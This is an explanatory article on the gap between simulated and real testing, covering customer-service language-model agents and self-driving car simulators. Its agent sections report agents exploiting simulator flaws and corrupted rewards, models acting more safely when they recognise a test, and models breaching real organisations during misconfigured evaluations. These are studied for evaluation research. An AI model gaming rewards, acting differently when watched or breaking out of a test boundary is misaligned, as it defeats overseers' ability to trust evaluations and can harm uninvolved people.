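Language-model agents, which act through software instead of motors, also have a simulation gap. They call tools, which are programs that look up an order, book a flight or open a web page. An agent writes a command, reads the text that comes back, and decides what to do next. Developers mostly train and test these agents on substitutes for the real services, because an agent experimenting in a live shop could delete a customer's order, and nobody could reset the shop afterwards.

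Some simulations replace real websites with practice ones. WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million products, and WebArena contains working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. Other simulations use mock tools, which return an answer without doing the work. In *PhGPO* (2026), a second language model receives the tool's name, the agent's request and the most recent tool calls, and writes a short reply that resembles a real one. *CM2* (2026) calls this kind of simulation the dominant approach, because connecting an agent to real services and maintaining the connections takes a lot of engineering. Language models also play the users who ask the agent for help.

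Robot simulators are inaccurate largely because physics is hard to compute. Software is easier to copy, since a second installation of a database program behaves like the first. The gap for software agents comes instead from the data in the copy and from the outside services and people that developers have to imitate.

### One customer-service episode

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. In one shop task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. Almost everything around the agent is simulated:

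| Part | In the test | In a real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A language model with written instructions | A person who wants a refund |
| Records | An invented database | The shop's own records |
| Tools | Programs that read and change the invented database | Programs that also move money and goods |
| Score | An automatic check of the final database | Whether the customer got what they needed |

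In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave this task to both a person and a simulated customer played by GPT-4o. The simulated customer explained the problem politely and gave a name and postcode in full sentences. The agent found the order at once, and the customer confirmed the order number, the item and the refund method in one message. The conversation took three turns.

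The person took eight. They typed only the name and postcode, the agent failed to verify them, and they had to try again with a customer ID. When the agent asked which order they meant, they weren't sure. Both customers had first given the same name and postcode, so the failed verification came from the agent or from chance. The person's brevity and uncertainty are more typical of the differences that Zhou and colleagues found across all the tasks.

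### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in 77.8% of those with the model that produced the highest success rate. Most of the other general-purpose models also produced a higher rate than people did. Four models specially trained to imitate users produced lower rates, which the team attributes to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

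The table compares GPT-4o's messages with people's.

| Share of customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Propose a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tend to volunteer information, and they rarely complain. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The human customer told it so bluntly and repeatedly, while the simulated customer apologised and offered another booking. An agent tested only on such simulated customers gets little practice at asking for missing details or dealing with annoyance. But the team counted these behaviours by matching words and phrases, so the counts don't show how customers reacted to particular mistakes.

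Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a second comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times in each shop task, and then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks with the same agent. To measure the mismatch, the team used an expected calibration error:

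$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with Americans. The simulated average was 50%, because the team had chosen equal numbers of tasks at simulated success rates from 0% to 100%. The calibration error was 15.1 points, larger than the gap of about 5 points between the averages, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the averages. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%.

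Some of this error would appear even if the simulated customers were perfect. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. Chance failures of this kind don't explain the overestimate at the 60% level, although that result depends on only three tasks.

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping tasks by their average result across all the simulators. They also measured the calibration error between different groups of people, which was 8.1 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. A simulator can therefore produce roughly the right success rates at each level of difficulty while writing very differently from a person.

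The mismatch also depends on who the people are. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and with 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A benchmark that uses a single simulated customer hides the difference between these groups.

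The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people. That figure may be too high for real shops, because the participants were working from an instruction sheet that they could misread or follow only in part, while customers with a real problem already know what they want. The human results in both studies are closer to reality than the simulated ones, but they still come from role-play.

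Telling the simulator to behave more like a person didn't work well when Zhou and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks. They instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

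Neither study tests whether simulated and real users rank agents in the same order, which is what developers most need from a benchmark. Seshadri and colleagues used only one agent, and Zhou and colleagues tried a second agent only with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking, much as robotics teams do with paired trials.

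Simulations of longer jobs leave out more of the real work. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an agent has to build a customer-service agent for a simulated client. Every rule it needs is in a document or known to the client, and the documents never contradict each other. *τ^τ-Bench* acknowledges that real clients disagree among themselves, change their minds and leave requirements unwritten, and that it doesn't measure how well an agent notices missing requirements, which is part of the job.

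### Training in environments that a language model generates

A language model can also replace the practice website. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, a text version of a world model. The team trained a fairly small language model on several thousand recorded runs from each of three environments. When the agent clicks a button, this model receives the task, the history of the episode and a few similar examples from a store of past experience. It reasons in writing about what the click would do, then describes the next page as a simple list of its contents. It also assigns the reward, which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

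The same model invents new tasks by varying old ones. To choose which to vary, the program lets the agent attempt each task $n$ times and calculates the variance of the rewards:

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \bar{r}\right)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average. With rewards of 0 and 1, $V$ is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed. The program therefore concentrates on tasks that are hard for the agent but possible.

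Chen's team tested agents based on three language models, each with two reinforcement learning methods. These are the success rates for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with one method:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld (household tasks) | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the original environment | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Generated environment only | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Generated environment, then 5,000 original steps | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

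Skills learned in the generated environment clearly transferred. Across all models and methods on WebShop and ALFWorld, training only in the generated environment gave a lower score than training in the original one in ten of 12 comparisons, by up to 9 points. Adding 5,000 steps in the original environment gave a higher score in nine of 12. On WebArena, agents trained only in the generated environment solved 9% to 15% of the tasks, although the paper's text puts the figure above 30%. Agents trained on WebArena itself solved 5% to 7%. That comparison favours DreamGym, because the team could run only four copies of the site at once and some runs failed for technical reasons.

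The original environments are also simulations. WebShop has no real customers or stock, and ALFWorld describes its household in text. The results show transfer from a generated simulator to a conventional one, but they don't measure the remaining gap between a conventional simulator and a live website.

Chen and colleagues argue that a training environment doesn't have to be realistic as long as its rewards are correct and its responses make sense. They base this on a looser version of the simulation lemma. Simulator errors can affect the agent's score both before and after training, so an improvement in simulation guarantees a real one only if it exceeds twice the lemma's limit on that error, plus a penalty for how much the policy changed. Suppose the rewards are correct and at most 1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the simulator assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes at each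 step. The limit is then 1.8, so the simulated improvement has to exceed 3.6 plus the penalty, on a scale that ends at 10. The team suggests that reward and transition errors can both be very small in practice, but it doesn't measure either. It had GPT-4o grade 100 generated episodes for qualities such as consistency, and those grades can't show how often the rewards were wrong.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, includes tests on live services. The team trained a much larger simulator on over 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, search engines and other software. When they trained an agent with the simulator but gave the simulator no special instructions, the agent's success rate on Tool Decathlon, a set of tasks across 32 applications, fell slightly from 32.4% to 31.5%. They then gave the simulator details of each environment's hidden state and told it to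 introduce difficulties such as errors and incomplete results. The success rate rose to 36.1%, and on MCPMark, another set of tool tasks, it rose from 21.5% to 33.8%. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent benefited from the added difficulties or from the simulator's extra information about the environments.

The team also trained search agents in fictional worlds, with invented products, companies and statistics. An agent can't answer questions about these worlds from memory, and it is less likely to mistake a made-up search result for a fact about the real world. On WideSearch, a test in which agents fill in tables with information from the web, the agent's score for correct entries rose from 34.0 to 50.3 out of 100. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the first 60 training steps.

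The simulated search engine was designed to show summaries that hinted at the answer without giving it, so the agent that trained with it went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to opening four. Real summaries often contained the answer, and the agent that trained with them cut its page openings to 1.5. The simulator's unrealistic design happened to suit WideSearch, which rewards completeness, so opening more pages probably helped. For simple questions, the same habit would waste time and money.

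### Errors that an agent can learn to exploit

A language model can be a poor substitute for a database because it tends to give plausible answers. If an agent guesses an order number, a real shop's system returns an error, but a mock tool may invent a matching order, and the agent then learns that guessing works. A mock tool that is given only the most recent calls may also let the agent refund an order twice, because it has no record of the first refund. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, describes a broader problem called hallucination drift, in which an exploring agent reaches situations that were not in the simulator's training data and the simulator's replies become less and less realistic.

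The danger is greater when the simulator also calculates the reward. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) presents Simia-RL, a system in which a language model imitates an environment without data from the real one. According to the survey, the same model calculates the reward, and agents trained this way did better on a set of office tasks than agents trained in the real environment. But if a model wrongly treats an order as real, it may also reward the agent for refunding it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns of agents that optimise for corrupted rewards, and proposes checking simulators' predictions against programs that can carry out each action.

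Developers can avoid some of these errors by simulating less. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains customer-service agents on a working database that rejects any change that breaks the shop's rules, and it calculates the reward by comparing the final records with the correct ones. But a language model still plays the customer, and the researchers found that agents could exploit this simulated customer.

*LOGIGEN* trained one agent with a simulated customer whose wording was nearly the same each time and another with a more varied customer. The agent with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher rewards in training, but did worse on a separate benchmark. The researchers suggest that such an agent learns which phrases draw extra hints from the customer. Varying the customer helped for the same reason that domain randomisation helps robots. However, the benchmark's customers were also simulated,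 and *LOGIGEN*'s main results used the same language model as the customer in both training and testing. Those results could partly reflect skill at handling that particular model.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a robot policy that takes joint angles as input, a software agent built on a language model has been trained on text about AI testing. It may therefore identify a test from details such as an invented company name or an oddly convenient file, and better simulation may not fix this.

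In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they were aware of being tested than when they were not.

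Simulated customers may also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. In the 50-task experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 59% of the standard simulated customer's messages contained a long dash, compared with 1.7% of people's. If simulated and human messages were equally common, a message with a long dash would be about 35 times as likely to come from the simulator as from a person. The researchers didn't examine whether the agent noticed.

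An agent that can recognise tests may break rules much more often in real use than in testing. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of tasks it believes are real and 1% of tasks it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will break the rule in $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$ of them. If it never mistakes real work for a test, the rate in real use will be 10%. Running more of these tests would only estimate the 2.8% more precisely. To measure the 10% rate, developers would have to remove the clues that reveal a test or observe the agent in real use.

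The opposite error is to treat a real system as part of a test. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In a similar case, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also in July (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Even if the simulation is accurate, a flaw in the boundary around a test can harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

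## Driving software tested in simulation, on tracks and on roads

A self-driving car on a public road can injure people who never agreed to take part in a test, so developers first test the driving software as much as they can in simulation and on closed tracks. Track tests sometimes use virtual traffic around a real car.

### Why road testing isn't enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves on the road alone. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. Let $F$ be the probability of a death in any one mile. A fleet then has a probability of $(1-F)^n$ of driving $n$ miles without a death. To claim with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a company needs a record so long that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers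 would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to show that their death rate is below the human one, assuming nobody dies. If one person died, they would have to drive farther, about 435 million miles in total. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

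Testing for more common events takes far fewer miles. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and by the same formula a fleet could show that its rate was no higher by driving just under 4 million miles without an injury.

The estimate in years is out of date. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo (2026), which grew out of that project, reports nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. But the formula treats every mile as another trial of the same car on the same kind of road. A company that keeps changing its software and moving into new cities is testing a series of different cars, so strictly speaking only the miles since the last change count towards the 275 million.

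Safety engineers have other reservations about the RAND paper. In the email discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that it ignored two aerospace analyses published almost 25 years earlier. Phil Koopman replied that the paper was dated, because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations.

Simulated miles are cheap enough that a company could drive 275 million of them between software versions. Those miles would establish the death rate in the simulator, but whether they are evidence about the death rate on real roads depends on how the simulator works.

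### How a driving simulator works

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, is a typical recent example. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which uses it to evaluate driving software, describes how it works. The simulator tracks the car's position and places virtual cameras there. It draws what those cameras would see and passes the images to the driving software, which decides where to go. A model of the vehicle then moves the car, and the cycle repeats from the new position. AlpaSim runs the driving software, the image renderer, the other traffic, the controller and the physics as separate programs, so researchers can replace any one of them.

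A much cheaper test plays a recording to the software and compares the path it would have chosen with the path the human driver took. Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the software's choices don't affect the images it receives next. Suppose the software steers slightly to the right, enough to drift 10 centimetres off course every second. In the recording, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so each new image shows it centred again and the measured error stays small. In a closed-loop test, the software's steering moves the car, so after five seconds the car is half a metre off course and the cameras show a view that the software may never have been trained on. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, a competition for driving policies, uses closed-loop tests for this reason.

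*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, rendering synthetic views before the test begins so that the computer can evaluate many situations in parallel instead of waiting for each step to finish before starting the next. Across 83 driving planners, the method's scores correlated strongly with those from a closed-loop simulator, and it needed only a sixth as many interactions. Both sets of scores came from simulated tests rather than from driving on roads.

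### When the other cars can't react

Even a closed-loop simulator may use recorded movements for the rest of the traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) copies real intersections into the CARLA simulator and makes the other road users follow the exact paths that roadside sensors recorded. The developers chose this method, known as log replay, to preserve real behaviour, but they acknowledge that it is a simplification because the other road users do not respond to the car under test.

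The replay is only accurate while the tested car does roughly what the original car did. Suppose the original car drove at 15 metres per second, with another car following 20 metres behind at the same speed. The tested software detects a child near the kerb and slows the car to 10 metres per second. A real driver behind it would brake too, but the replayed car continues at 15 and hits the tested car after four seconds. The simulator then records a crash, even though the software was right to slow down.

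Replay can also make bad driving look safe. If a driver in the recording braked to let the original car merge, the replayed driver will brake at the same moment even if the tested car merges late and far too close. Engineers can discard obviously false crashes, but they see no sign that a success is false.

### Simulated drivers

The alternative is to give each simulated road user its own policy. Developers usually train these policies to imitate recorded drivers. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best imitation policies in a 2024 competition run by Waymo moved much like the people in the recordings but collided in about 4% of cases and left the road in 1 to 2%. The recordings were only nine seconds long, and the real drivers in them rarely or never collided or left the road. An engineer who finds a crash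 in such a simulation has to work out whether the tested car or a simulated driver caused it.

Cornelisse's team tried reinforcement learning instead. They put up to 64 copies of one policy into each of 10,000 recorded traffic scenes and gave every copy the place that its human counterpart had reached as a goal. The reward for a simulated driver was

$$R = c_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{reached goal}] - c_2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{collided}] - c_3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{left the road}]$$

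where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, and the constants set how much each event matters. This kind of training is called self-play, because the policy learns by dealing with copies of itself. After 24 hours on a single graphics card, the drivers reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 new scenes. Collisions fell to 0.44% and departures from the road to 0.31%.

The simulated drivers still crashed far more often than people do, about once every 10 kilometres. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, a difficult city to drive in. They say another self-play system, Gigaflow, drives 100,000 to a million kilometres between crashes.

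A simulated driver can have a low crash rate and still be unrealistic. Training doesn't reward the policy for hesitating, misjudging a gap or looking at a phone. Copies of one policy may also develop habits that work well with each other but that no human shares, much as the customer-service agents learned the phrases that worked on one simulated customer. To be useful for testing a self-driving car, a simulated driver should make human mistakes about as often as humans do, and neither imitation nor self-play has been shown to produce such a driver.

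### What companies claim for neural simulators

Older simulators draw their scenes as video games do. Newer ones reconstruct them from the recordings of real cars, often with the Gaussian splatting used for robot workspaces. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested the same driving system in reality, in a standard simulator and in one with reconstructed images. The system never completed the test scenario with standard images, but with reconstructed images it completed every run and stayed closer to the path it had taken in reality. The paper calls these results preliminary.

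Reconstruction has a weakness similar to log replay's. If the tested car leaves the recorded route, the virtual cameras face surfaces that no real camera filmed, and the image degrades. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation*, the company offers a separate model to repair flicker, mismatched lighting and other faults in such images. Waymo instead uses a generative world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that fills in whatever the recording lacks. The model produces both camera images and lidar data, the distances that a laser scanner measures. Engineers can change the weather or the road layout, or request a tornado or an elephant in plain language.

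Waymo claims its model stays realistic on routes far from the original drive, but its announcement does not include a measurement of how closely the software's behaviour in the model matches its behaviour on the road. For a rare event, such as meeting an elephant, there may be no real drive to compare with. World models of robot arms often showed a grasp succeeding where it should have failed, and a driving model could make the same kind of error about how a car handles on a flooded street.

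NVIDIA says that adding AlpaSim runs to real tests reduced the variance of key real-world measurements by up to 83%. The underlying paper, *Sim2Val* (2025), describes the simulator only as an internal one that reconstructs recorded drives. The paper's method is a version of the paired-trial correction described earlier. In one case, which measured how close the car came to something else at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation were as informative as 807 real samples alone.

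The correlation between simulated and real results exceeded 0.9, far higher than for most policies on the SO-101 arm. One likely reason is that the simulator rebuilds each scene from a real drive, so a car that came close in reality probably comes close in the simulation too. The closest distance to another car is also easier to compare than crashes, which are rare, because it can be measured on every drive. But a simulator could reproduce ordinary gaps between cars very well and still be wrong about the moments before a collision.

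Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, makes the boldest claim. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a realism score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World, which she leads the company in promoting as a standard for the industry. Waabi recreates a real drive in detail, lets the same version of the software drive through the copy, and compares the two paths:

$$\text{Realism score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

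Urtasun argues convincingly for pairing each simulated drive with a real drive through the same situation. Some researchers only check that a simulated car brakes hard about as often as a real one. The totals could match even if the simulated car brakes for pedestrians who aren't there and the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on a motorway. Comparing paired drives would reveal the difference.

The score is harder to interpret, because Urtasun doesn't specify what the distance is relative to or how many drives the company compared. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could end up an average of 1.5 metres from its real path and still score 99.7%. An error of 1.5 metres along the lane hardly matters, but the same error to the side would put the truck partly into the next lane.

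An average also hides rare failures. If 998 of 1,000 simulated drives scored 99.8% and the other two scored 50%, the average would still be 99.7%. Those two drives might be the only ones that mattered for safety. An average without a sample size is much too weak to support Urtasun's claim that the score is "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful.

### A model car tested in four ways

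A single test can mix simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out that a real onboard computer can process simulated images, and a real car can drive among virtual ones. Researchers can make one part of the test real at a time and see when the result changes, which helps them find the cause.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied the reality gap with a small model car called a Donkey Car. The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, and it drove around an indoor track of about 4 by 4 metres at well under walking pace. Four motion-capture cameras tracked its position to within a millimetre. The team also built a digital twin of the car and its tracks.

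The study tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a single neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed, and it had learned by imitation from 50 laps on the real track. In the modular system, one program grouped the depth sensor's readings into obstacles, another planned a path around them, and a third steered along the path.

Each system drove in up to four modes:

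- In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor readings were simulated.
- With a real car and simulated sensors, the physical car drove around the track, but the software saw only what the simulator drew for the car's current position. Engineers call this vehicle-in-the-loop testing.
- In mixed reality, the physical car used its own sensors, and the simulator inserted virtual obstacles into the readings.
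- In the real test, the car, sensors and obstacles were all physical.

On the easy course, the obstacles stood on straight sections where the car could detect them in good time. On the hard course, one stood in a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room with a different floor and a cluttered background. The team did not test the mode with simulated sensors on a real car there. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

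| System and course | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

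Pure simulation produced both false failures and false passes. The end-to-end system failed the hard course in simulation, but the real car completed it every time. The same system passed in the simulated new room, but the real car left the lane there in every run. The modular system also passed the hard course in simulation, where the real car failed half the time. Developers who relied on these results would have tried to repair the end-to-end system for a course it could already drive, and would have approved both systems for settings where the real car failed.

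Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the real test in every row. The modular system hit the obstacles in the same place, although it left the lane at slightly different points. The paths were similar too. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared them using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog walk the other without either turning back. For the end-to-end system on the hard course, the distance from the real path was 3.25 metres in pure simulation and 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

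### Why sensing mattered more than steering

The end-to-end results on the hard course separate the effects of simulated sensing from those of simulated actuation. With a real car and simulated sensors, the steering, acceleration and braking were real, but the system still failed all five runs. It stopped failing only when the car used its own camera. The simulated images were a poor match for those the network had trained on. On an image-similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.21 against real images of the same obstacles, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

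For the modular system, the team removed sensing by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs on the hard course, both in simulation and on the real track. The distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The earlier failures on the real track had come from the depth sensor and the program that interpreted its readings, which detected some obstacles too late. This weakness didn't show up in simulation because the simulated readings were cleaner.

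The simulated car didn't handle much like the real one. Given the same throttle commands for three seconds, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car went 0.87 metres further. The simulated car's left turns had a radius 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Its right turns were nearly correct, and the team suspects that somebody had calibrated the simulated car on right turns. The paper also reports that the simulated car's average speed was 70% too low, which is hard to reconcile with it travelling further in the same time. These errors probably did little harm because the driving systems used feedback to correct their steering. When the car followed waypoints with feedback, its simulated path was within about 0.13 metres of the real one except on sharp turns, where the difference was 0.38 metres.

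How far the finding applies to full-size cars is uncertain. A model car at this speed can correct almost any steering error before it matters, while a real car on a wet motorway may skid. The model car also doesn't reproduce a real car's suspension or the way its weight shifts in a bend. The choice of simulator made the result more likely too, because its images weren't photorealistic and the end-to-end network had been trained only on real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge both points but still expect similar problems, of a different size, in industrial simulators.

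The number of runs is also small. If the modular system's four failures had been distributed at random across the eight simulated and eight real runs, all four would have occurred in real runs about 4% of the time. Repeated runs on one course also can't show how often simulation would be wrong on other courses.

The success of mixed reality is not very surprising, because the room, the floor and the lane markings were real and only the obstacles were virtual. Inserting virtual obstacles into the camera image worked best for a single obstacle straight ahead. With two obstacles 1.6 metres away, the outlines of the virtual and real ones overlapped by only 29%. The method also needs a car, a track and a tracking system, and it runs no faster than real time, so it can't replace the millions of miles that a company drives in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using pure simulation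 to search widely for problems and the other modes to replay the cases that matter.

### A full-size car on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues had tried that sequence with a full-size car in 2020, in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The car ran Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The team wrote a formal description of a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and used a program to vary the details in simulation and find safe and unsafe cases. They then repeated some of these cases on a test track in California, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

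Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore good at finding cases worth testing, and its errors were more often false alarms than missed dangers, which is preferable in a safety test.

The second figure is less reassuring than it seems. The two shares match 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15 runs. With counts that small, the true share of simulated passes that fail on the track could be as high as 28%. Even one in 15 would be far too many for a company to treat simulated passes as proof of safety, since human drivers go hundreds of thousands of miles between serious crashes. The result supports using simulation to choose track tests, but it is little evidence that simulation can replace them.

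### Making rare dangers common

Most miles on a track or in a simulator teach engineers nothing, because nothing dangerous happens in them. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the result for the change. Statisticians call the correction importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a traffic situation $x$ on real roads and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $c_i$ is 1 when the car crashes in test $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated crash rate in real traffic is

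$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Suppose that on real roads another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and that the self-driving car crashes in 2% of these encounters. Engineers would have to drive 100 million miles to see about 20 such crashes. If the test produces a dangerous cut-in every 10 miles instead, they will see about 20 crashes in 10,000 miles. Dangerous cut-ins are 10,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so each crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is therefore 0.002 crashes in 10,000 miles, or one per 5 million miles, which matches the real rate and takes 99.99% less driving.

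Engineers at the University of Michigan claimed a saving of that size. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how they put a real self-driving car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. They trained these vehicles by reinforcement learning on real traffic data. They had removed the long stretches where everyone behaves as expected, leaving moments such as a driver running a red light. Such moments are rare on the road, a problem that Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls the "curse of rarity".

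Removing the uneventful stretches also helps with the statistics. The weight for a drive is the product of $p/q$ over every decision the other drivers make. If the test changed the behaviour of every vehicle at every moment, a few drives would get enormous weights and the estimate would depend almost entirely on them. If the virtual drivers behave normally except at a handful of critical moments, nearly all the factors equal 1 and the estimate is much steadier.

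The method depends on $p$, which comes from a model of traffic. If drivers cut in every 20,000 miles and the model assumes every 100,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and more testing won't reveal the error because every test uses the same wrong weight. A danger missing from the model never appears in the test, so it adds nothing to the estimate. The virtual drivers also have to be dangerous in the way people are. A car that copes with a virtual driver's swerve may still fail when a real driver swerves, brakes and swerves back.

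Using a real car on a track removes one source of error, because the brakes and tyres are real, but the traffic around the car is no more realistic than in simulation. So although accelerated testing saves a great deal of driving, someone still has to watch ordinary traffic for long enough to learn how often dangerous events occur. The Michigan group collects this data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit.

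### What regulators ask of a simulator

European regulators accept simulated tests as part of the evidence for approving a self-driving car, provided the manufacturer also shows why the simulator can be trusted. The EU set out this requirement, which it called a credibility assessment, in its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426). This assessment closely follows guidance from the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations for much of the world. The forum's members had set a target of June 2026 for a global regulation on automated driving.

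Both texts cover five properties of a simulator. Capability is what the simulator can represent and what risks come with using it. Accuracy is how well it reproduces real-world measurements. Correctness is whether its code and data are sound. Usability covers the training of the people who run it and how the company manages it. Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the particular car and the conditions that car will drive in.

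The EU rules require the manufacturer to document the simulator's assumptions and limits, the origin of its data, and how sensitive its results are to changes in its inputs. The manufacturer must also compare simulated results with physical tests and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The rules set no single accuracy figure for all simulators, so the manufacturer proposes a measure and a threshold and defends them to the approval authority. The authority also audits the company's safety management and has the car tested physically.

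Leaving the threshold open makes sense, because no single threshold suits every use. The model car's simulator produced the right result for both driving systems on the easy course and the wrong result for both on the hard course, so someone who compared results only on easy courses would have approved the simulator. An authority that receives a score like Waabi's would need to know which and how many situations the company compared, and what happened in the worst of them.

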